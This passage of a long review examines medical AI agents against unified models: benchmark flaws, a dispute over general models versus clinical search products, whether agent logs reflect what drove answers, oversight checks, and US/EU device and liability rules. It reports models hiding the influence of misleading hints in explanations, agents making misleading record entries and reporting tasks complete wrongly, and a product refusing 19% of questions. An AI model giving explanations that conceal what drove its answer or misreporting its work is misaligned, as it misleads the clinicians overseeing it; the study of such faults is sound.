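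GPT-5.4 may also have had no access to the images when it ran as an agent. The same software ran Qwen3-8B, which accepts only text and still scored 27.8, less than four points below GPT-5.4. On the abdominal scan, GPT-5.4's first call failed, and it diagnosed a clot in the lung, as though the scan showed the chest. If GPT-5.4 received only a file name and had to learn about the image from the tools, the comparison was between a model with access to the images and one without, which alone could produce a gap of this size.

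The test software probably caused many of the protocol errors. It required agents to write their requests as text in a fixed ReAct-style layout, although current models have function calling for this purpose. Gemini 3 Flash followed the layout in only 3.4% of steps, compared with 44.2% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Yet Gemini 3 Flash used CXReasonAgent's tools reliably. In the failed call on the abdominal scan, GPT-5.4 added a sentence of interpretation to the arguments, a mistake that a strict schema can prevent.

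However, protocol errors explain less of the low scores than the developers suggest. In a separate analysis that also includes GPT-4o, 12.1% of runs without a protocol error ended in a correct answer, compared with 10.7% of all runs, which implies about 9.9% for runs with an error. For commercial models, the difference was even smaller (14.3% against about 13.9%). An agent that guesses without calling any tool also makes no protocol error, which may be why error-free runs were hardly more accurate.

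The count of missing calls is also hard to interpret. The instructions for drafting the reference sequences required at least two calls per task, so an agent that found the answer with one call was still counted as making too few. GPT-5.4 made no calls in its best setting. Claude Opus 4.6 never matched the first step of the reference sequence but had the second-highest score of the 18 agents.

The scores for correct routing have a different problem, because the reference sequences seem to supply the tools' results as well as the choice of tools. A language model drafted these sequences after being given the correct answer, and people then corrected them. For a chest scan whose correct answer is "bowel herniation", the reference result for one region already includes the conclusion that loops of bowel in the chest confirm a herniation. A real tool might have missed the loops. Claude Opus 4.6's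 score of 66.4 is therefore probably higher than better routing alone would achieve.

### Did MedCTA score the three settings the same way?

The published scores suggest that agents choosing their own tools could earn partial credit, while answers in the other settings were marked either right or wrong. With 107 tasks, each right answer is worth 0.93 points. All ten scores without tools correspond to whole numbers of right answers, such as 65 for GPT-5.4, and so do the scores with correct routing (53 and 71). None of the 18 scores for agents choosing their own tools does. For example, GPT-5.4's score of 31.54 would mean 33.7 right answers.

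Scoring every system by the same rule might make the agents look worse. The 18 agents' headline scores average 18.9, well above the 10.7% in the analysis of protocol errors, and adding GPT-4o can't account for the difference. The lower figure may count only fully correct answers. If so, partial credit raised the agents' headline scores, and their true gap to the models without tools is larger than the table shows.

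The automated grading needs checking too. A clinician rated the reasoning in 144 runs by four of the agents and gave GPT-5.4 an average of 37.9 out of 100. The automated judge's three reasoning scores for GPT-5.4 average 16.8, though they cover all 107 tasks and the clinician rated 36. Another reason for doubt is that Gemini 3 Flash scores below LLaVA-Med without tools, although LLaVA-Med is much weaker on other tests.

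Some of the questions are also poor tests of clinical skill. One involves calculating the difference between two bars in a chart, and another involves identifying a cell type in what appears to be a roundworm. A third requires naming the methods used to find cancer in lymph nodes, but the accepted answer includes the Southern blot, a laboratory technique that appears in neither the figure nor the reference search result. The accepted answer for a neck scan is a coronal (front-facing) view, but the explanation describes a round airway between symmetrical soft tissues, which is how a horizontal slice looks.

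MedCTA is therefore good evidence that a badly fitting agent program can make a strong model much worse, but it reveals little about the value of tools. Rerunning GPT-5.4 with the images attached in every setting, function calling switched on and a single scoring rule could separate the effect of the tools from that of the agent program.

They could also add newer models, since the public leaderboard lists only the original 18. Agents look better on a different task in Scale AI's *CliniCARE-Bench*, which has 750 cases from MIMIC-IV, built from 25 scenarios that clinicians wrote. An agent searches the patient's record and answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". The best of 16 systems was right in 76.1% of cases. When Scale AI gave credit only for correct answers reached without shortcuts that a board of clinicians had prohibited, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points and the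 ranking changed.

A model with no access to the record could not investigate such a case, so testing the model alone is not a useful control there. A better control puts the relevant part of the record into the prompt, as in the ClinSeekAgent paper.

### Specialist pathology models as tools

Oncology provides a more direct test of specialist tools. At a molecular tumor board, cancer specialists review a patient's tissue images, blood tests, genetic findings and history to recommend treatment. *MTBBench* (2025) turns such cases into questions and runs the same language models on them with and without extra tools. In both settings, the controller model requests files, including images, so it can look at the evidence even without the extra tools. In MedCTA, it was uncertain whether the controller could do this.

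For tissue images, the agent can call two specialist models. One is CONCH, which was trained on more than a million pairs of tissue images and captions. The language model sends it an image and a list of possible descriptions, and CONCH returns the one that fits best, with a rough confidence level. If the right description isn't on the list, CONCH can only return a wrong one. The other model estimates what percentage of cells a stain has marked. Like the cup-to-disc ratio in the glaucoma test, this would be hard for a language model to measure from the image alone.

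The image track has 15 questions for each of 26 patients with head and neck cancer:

| Task | Questions | Typical 95% interval for one model's score | Specialist tool for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images | 234 | ±6 points | Yes |
| Blood tests | 104 | ±8 points | No |
| Survival and recurrence | 52 | ±13 points | Only through the tissue images |

Tools raised accuracy in most comparisons, by up to 9.0 percentage points. Smaller models tended to gain most, and Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B had some of the largest improvements on tissue images. Mistral Small gained only 0.6 points on those images, perhaps because it already did well on them without tools. Qwen2.5 32B was clearly worse at predicting survival and recurrence with tools than without them.

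The gain on tissue images is plausible because the tools supply information directly relevant to those questions. On 234 questions, 9 points is about 21 more correct answers. But this gain is the largest of 30 results (ten models on three tasks), so luck probably contributed. The published intervals are also probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if all questions were independent, although errors on nine questions about the same patient's tissue can be correlated.

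The agents' accuracy also rose on blood-test questions, although they had no tool for blood tests. The developers suggest that better information about the tissue helped the models understand the whole case. Simpler explanations are that the instructions for using tools changed how the models worked, or that the rise was chance. Either would also have affected the tissue questions, so only the amount by which the gain on tissue questions exceeds the gain on blood-test questions is good evidence for the pathology tools.

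A second track has 183 questions about survival, progression and recurrence in 40 cancer patients followed over time. The agent can search PubMed, a database of medical papers, and the software adds DrugBank descriptions of the drugs in the patient's files. The largest gain was 11.2 points, but the intervals are about ±10 to ±14 points. Counting how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong would show more precisely whether that gain is real.

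*MTBBench* compares models that choose which tools to call with models working without tools, so it can't show how much the agents lost through bad calls. The models it tested date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may gain less from these pathology tools, as GPT-5.5 gained less from MedRAX's tools, though an exact percentage of stained cells would still be hard to estimate from the image alone.

### General models against clinical search products

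The most disputed comparison of 2026 concerns OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which many doctors already use. Both answer clinical questions with language models and collections of medical literature. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that three general-purpose models outperformed them on 500 MedQA exam questions and 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations.

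*Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026, with newer models and a third test. The third test used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, had asked an internal GPT chatbot. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer. The table takes these ratings from the journal's *Peer Review File* and the other scores from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

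| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Clinicians' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The clinicians' questions are the best evidence of the three, partly because they had never been public. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have trained on them. Kucharski reports in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence raised the same objection. The three general models also judged the HealthBench answers, and OpenAI's model came first on that test, which OpenAI created. On the clinicians' questions, physicians often disagreed about individual answers, but all 12 ranked the general models above the two clinical products. They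 found no significant difference in harmful content or invented facts.

A reviewer objected that the systems were tested under unequal conditions. The team sent questions to the general models through an API, a direct connection for software, with fixed settings. It typed the questions for OpenEvidence and UpToDate into a web browser, where hidden instructions and length limits could have affected the answers. The reviewer added that both products are reference works, not programs for answering exam questions in free text.

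Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the clinical products offered no public API, and that using browsers for the general models would have added hidden settings without removing any from the clinical ones. They acknowledged the difference as a limitation and added the clinicians' questions to make the test more realistic. In the second round, the reviewer accepted that the team had no choice but considered the problem unsolved, and suggested matching the length or format of the answers.

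The reply justifies the method better than the conclusion. Doctors use these products through a browser, so the test fairly compares what doctors get from them. But a short default answer could lower the score for completeness, so the test does not show that the medical literature behind the products is useless. OpenEvidence's lowest rating was for clarity (2.84), which the team attributes to communication rather than knowledge. If the overall rating is a plain average of the four criteria, OpenEvidence's other three ratings average about 3.37.

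Refusals could matter even more, because UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the clinicians' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for most of the other systems. If each refusal received the lowest rating of 1, UpToDate's remaining answers would average about 3.68, slightly above Gemini's overall 3.62. Declining may be the right response to a question the product's sources don't cover, so a fair comparison would report refusals separately from answer quality.

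The questions may also have favored the general models, because clinicians had chosen to ask them of a GPT chatbot. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) quotes Adam Rodman, a Boston physician who looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model. If NYU's clinicians do the same, the sample contains few of the simple lookups that OpenEvidence handles well.

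OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed relevant interests under the journal's rules. A later preprint found OpenEvidence better than the general models, but Spichak notes that the company helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. Neither result settles the question, and a test by a group with no stake in either kind of product would be more convincing.

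The study is only indirect evidence about imaging tools, because the products search text, and a literature search can't replace a measurement of the heart or the optic cup. The study compared whole products that differ in their language models, sources and instructions. The general models also had search switched on, so no models were tested without tools. The results are more relevant to a hospital choosing a guideline search for an agent, because they show that a specialized medical product is not automatically better than a strong general model with web search. To measure what the specialized literature adds, researchers would have to connect it to one of those general models and run the same questions with and without it, but the lack of a public API prevents this.

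## Checking, updating and supervising a system in use

If a hospital's AI system reports an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, a radiologist deciding whether to sign the report can check more in an agent's log than in a unified model's written explanation. But the log only makes patients safer if radiologists catch more errors with it.

### Do records help clinicians catch errors?

The closest evidence on agents' records measures physicians' trust, not how many errors the records help them catch. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed three physicians how OpenAI's o3 model had worked through 315 cases with images, both with and without its tools. The physicians preferred the tool-using record in 84.1% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. When they rejected it, the model had usually repeated steps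 without making progress or misapplied information it had retrieved.

The physicians also ranked the final answers from both versions of o3 and from GPT-4o. They put 23.9% of the wrong answers from o3 with tools in first place, compared with 27.4% of the wrong answers from o3 without tools. That difference could easily be due to chance. Ranking is also a poor measure of missed errors, because one of the three answers has to come first even if all are wrong. o3 was right more often with tools (34.9% against about 22%), so the physicians may have been responding to better answers rather than to the visible steps.

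Yan and colleagues chose an older model because users can't see the tool calls that newer ones make. A hospital that wants to inspect an agent's work should therefore make access to the full log a condition of purchase.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations more directly in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

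| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The team concludes that step-by-step explanations help physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, since radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the explanation as with the diagnosis alone. But only four of the 20 step-by-step answers were wrong, so the 30% is a rough figure. The ranked list did worst, although it mentions alternatives.

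In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 69.9% of correct AI advice without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the explanations made the advice more persuasive without helping people tell good advice from bad. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* covers 13 studies that measured performance with explained advice. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

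A hospital could test whether its system's log is useful by inserting known errors into test cases and counting how many its radiologists catch with and without the log.

### Does the record match what drove the answer?

An explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. One way to check is to remove something the explanation mentions and see whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six language models answer 150 medical exam questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time, and the answer changed only 23.3% of the time.

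The other concepts may still have played a part. If a patient has a fever, a cough and an opacity on the X-ray, a model can still diagnose pneumonia without the cough. This may also explain why deletions changed right answers less often than wrong ones, since several facts usually support a right answer.

Misleading hints are a cleaner test because the tester knows what was added. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a hint naming a wrong option to each of 100 exam questions. Three commercial models from 2025 chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude 4.1 Opus mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did.

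In *RadAgent*, Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) tested how false hints affect both designs. Their agent takes a draft report from CT-Chat, a vision-language model for chest CT, and checks it with ten tools. For 1,000 scans, they added a false hint to the request, such as a claim that the scan shows calcified arteries. The agent kept 83.7% of the findings it had originally got right, compared with 58.9% for CT-Chat alone. When a hint changed a finding, the agent's report or log reflected the hint's influence in 37.0% of cases, while CT-Chat's reports never did.

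The agent's record was therefore more informative, but in 63% of those cases a reviewer would find no sign of what had changed the finding. The comparison also favored the agent because the test counted a mention anywhere in its log, while CT-Chat produces only a report.

A log reliably records which calls the software made and what the tools returned, but not how the controller used the results. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined wrong answers from language models with tools, not specifically in medicine. In 34.6% of those answers, the model had received a result that contradicted its reasoning and continued anyway. *FaithEyes* (2026) cites similar work on general image agents, in which only about half of the correct answers came with a tool call that captured what the question asked about.

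Developers can test whether an agent's evidence affects its decision. *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025) hid the image region that its agent had used and ran the case again, which showed that the region did affect the decision. Developers can also shorten the link between evidence and conclusion by having code draw the conclusion from the measurement, as in CXReasonAgent.

Unified models can provide heatmaps, which color the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the model's output. In *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), the heatmaps from every medical vision-language model tested failed at least one of three checks, while those from ordinary X-ray classifiers passed all three. A radiologist should not treat a unified model's heatmap as equivalent to a measured outline.

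### Replacing one part or retraining the whole

A hospital can update its agent by replacing a guideline document when the guideline changes, or by connecting a better outlining tool when one appears. *MAM* (Zhou, Song and Shen, 2025) gives the cost of updating unified models as one reason for dividing diagnosis among several agents, but its main results measure accuracy, not the effects of replacing a component.

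Replacing a tool with a more accurate one can make the whole system worse if developers have tuned the rest of the system to the old tool's errors. Suppose a tool always draws the optic cup 5% too tall. To catch patients whose true cup-to-disc ratio is at least 0.60, the developers set the cut-off at 0.63. If a patient's true ratio is 0.62, the old tool measures it as 0.65 and the system flags the case. A perfectly accurate new tool measures 0.62, which is below the cut-off, so the system misses the case.

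An engineer can find and change a cut-off, but similar adjustments may be hidden in a trained controller's weights. RadAgent's controller was trained by reinforcement learning to choose tools and query them. On an outside dataset, the agent scored below CT-Chat on one overall measure before this training and above it afterwards. Some of that gain could disappear if the tools changed. CSRL's controller, which learned when to overrule six particular tools, has the same weakness. In EATS, the stored grades for a replaced tool would be out of date.

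Retraining a unified model changes weights that all its tasks share, so it can worsen performance on tasks that nobody meant to change. This may have happened when Google extended MedGemma to scans and slides.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New guideline | Questions it covers, and whether the search still returns the old version |
| New measuring tool | The tool on local images, every cut-off that uses its output, and every task that calls it |
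| New controller | Every task, because the controller chooses and interprets all the tools |
| Retrained unified model | Every task and modality, including those with no new training data |

Retesting a unified model after an update can take much more work than retesting an agent after replacing one of its tools. If a system makes no serious errors in 300 test cases, its true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%. Med-PaLM M was built for 14 tasks, so testing 300 cases per task would take 4,200 cases. If only two of an agent's tasks use the replaced tool, retesting them takes 600 cases, and the agent's logs show which tasks they are.

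Either kind of system can also change without the hospital doing anything. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, point out that OpenAI offered no dated version of GPT-6.1-Sol, so the company may update the model behind that name. A hospital that uses such a model should regularly rerun a fixed set of cases to detect changes. Downloaded weights stay the same until someone replaces them.

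### Approval, review and referral

A clinician can approve actions before they happen, review them afterwards, or see only the cases the system refers. Only prior approval can stop every wrong order before it reaches a patient. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, recommend it for high-impact actions. With a unified model, the clinician usually has one report to approve, but an agent may make ten or more tool calls per case, and approving each one could take longer than doing the work by hand.

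Eminovic and colleagues' results suggest that approval matters most when an agent writes an entry or reports a task as complete. Six agents handled simulated radiology paperwork, such as recording whether anyone had told the referring doctor about a finding. They made 45% of their serious errors when writing an entry, 55% when reporting the task as complete, and none when reading records.

The team also tested how much of the checking they could automate. Software applied fixed rules to each entry before the system saved it, and a second language model then checked the entries that passed. Serious errors occurred in 19.4% of attempts without these checks, 16.7% with the rules alone and 13.2% with both.

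In one case, a CT scan showed an unexpected clot in the lung, and nobody had yet told the referring doctor. An older X-ray report mentioned a phone call about fluid around the lung. The agent copied the mention of that call into its summary of the CT, which could have suggested that the doctor already knew about the CT findings. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to a different examination. The agent then corrected the entry and asked that someone report the clot in person.

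Such checks also stop a lot of correct work. With both kinds of check, the software blocked 595 actions in 546 attempts, and about two-thirds of those blocks were unnecessary. The checks prevented a serious error in roughly 34 attempts, or about one for every 18 blocks. An agent can easily revise a blocked entry, but a clinician who had to handle every block might stop reading them carefully.

Many of the remaining errors came from plausible but misleading documents, such as an outside letter naming the wrong side of the body. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of attempts, whether or not they then made a serious error, so they usually misjudged it rather than overlooked it. People can also tamper with a system's inputs, so a hospital has to control who can add or change them.

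Reviewing finished work takes less time, but it depends on clinicians noticing the system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The experiment shows that bad advice can strongly influence even experts, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in a clinic.

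Explanations do not reliably protect against this. In a study of 457 clinicians cited in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), biased AI advice with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognize the bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* links over-reliance to how hard an answer is to verify. This is a good argument for an agent's log, because a radiologist can compare a logged outline with the film in seconds.

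Referral takes the least clinician time. HetMedAgent refers cases when its combined uncertainty is high. *MedTRACE* reports that its agent referred 12.6% of cases to a human and made unsupported diagnostic errors in 8.3%. A competing system referred more cases (14.8%) and still made more of these errors (11.5%), so better confidence estimates can both improve safety and save time.

A rule that refers only low-confidence cases to clinicians can't catch confident mistakes, and *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* found that wrong answers often looked confident and well supported. A hospital can estimate how many such mistakes it misses by sending a random sample of the unreferred cases, perhaps one in 20, to a clinician who hasn't seen the system's answer. Dinc and Ardic recommend tracking how often clinicians override the system. A falling override rate needs investigation, because it could mean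 the system has improved or clinicians have stopped checking.

### Device rules in the United States

US law regulates software according to its intended use. A product sold to diagnose disease is usually a medical device, but a general-purpose language model does not become one just because a doctor asks it a question. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A guideline search that displays its sources might qualify. The exemption excludes software that analyzes medical images, so a chest X-ray agent would not qualify even if it kept a complete log.

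A manufacturer can also get approval for future changes through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorizes the plan with the device, later changes that follow it need no new application. Such a plan suits retraining a segmentation tool better than switching to a new controller, because a new controller's effects are harder to specify in advance.

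The FDA has not settled how to regulate generative AI, which includes the language models in both designs. In August 2026, it requested comments on a discussion paper about assessing devices that use generative AI before sale and monitoring them afterwards (FDA, 2026). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that its 26 questions cover agentic systems as well as foundation models.

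The law firm Katten summarizes the main proposals. Requirements would depend on a device's clinical significance and autonomy, so an agent that places orders would probably face stricter ones than a model that drafts reports. Manufacturers would test a device's competence on benchmarks and then confirm it clinically, an approach modeled on physician training. They might also have to monitor the foundation model their product is built on.

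The developer of a foundation model could file information about it with the FDA. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), this file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper received more than 500 comments, with competing views on how to regulate these devices.

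After the paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The closest US product to a unified model may be Aidoc's CT software, which in 2025 received its first clearance based on the company's CARE foundation model. The software raises alerts about specific findings instead of writing answers.

### Device rules in the European Union

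Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an independent body. Prof. Valmed, a German product, passed one in 2025. It is close to a model with retrieval, as it uses a language model to answer doctors' questions from a collection of medical documents.

The AI Act of 2024 classes AI in such devices as high-risk and adds duties for it. The system must keep logs, and its design must let a human supervise it and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. These duties do not yet apply in late 2026. The original text set August 2027 as the start date for medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028.

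Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models. Once the high-risk rules apply, suppliers of other components will have to agree in writing to give the device maker the information it needs, but the Act exempts most free, open-source tools. A company that builds an agent from open segmentation models will therefore have to find out for itself how their developers trained and tested them.

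A planned change does not require a new assessment under the Act if the maker described it in the original one, because it then does not count as a substantial modification. The maker must also satisfy the device regulation's own rules on significant changes.

### Patient data and responsibility

An agent can send patient data to several companies while it works on one case. It may send images to an imaging service, the patient's history to a hosted language model and search terms to a literature database. Even search terms can identify a patient if they combine a rare disease with an age and an occupation.

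Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, an outside company that handles identifiable patient data for a hospital generally has to sign a contract called a business associate agreement. The EU's data protection regulation requires a similar contract and restricts data transfers to other countries. Each outside tool therefore adds legal work and another place where data could leak. But privacy depends more on where the software runs than on which design it uses, because a unified model hosted by a vendor also sends data out, while an agent whose controller and tools all run inside the hospital does not.

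Responsibility for an error is harder to settle. Suppose an outlining tool draws the heart too narrow, the controller accepts the measurement, and a radiologist signs a report that calls the heart normal. If the log records the outline and the version of each component, an investigator can see that the tool made the first error. With a unified model, the investigator has only the film, the answer and any explanation the model gave. Neither record determines who is legally liable, because the controller could have rejected the outline and the radiologist could have noticed the error.

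In the United States, state malpractice and product liability law would mostly decide such a case. The EU's new product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and a court can order a company to disclose evidence, which could include logs. National law still governs the clinician's own negligence.

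Clinicians can also pass errors to the agent. In a pilot study, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), researchers gave an imaging agent false findings after it had stated its answer. How readily the agent deferred depended on the source they named, though they caution that their comparison of sources was less clean than an earlier one with human readers. A useful log must therefore include what the clinician told the agent, or an investigator could blame the controller for an error that a person introduced.
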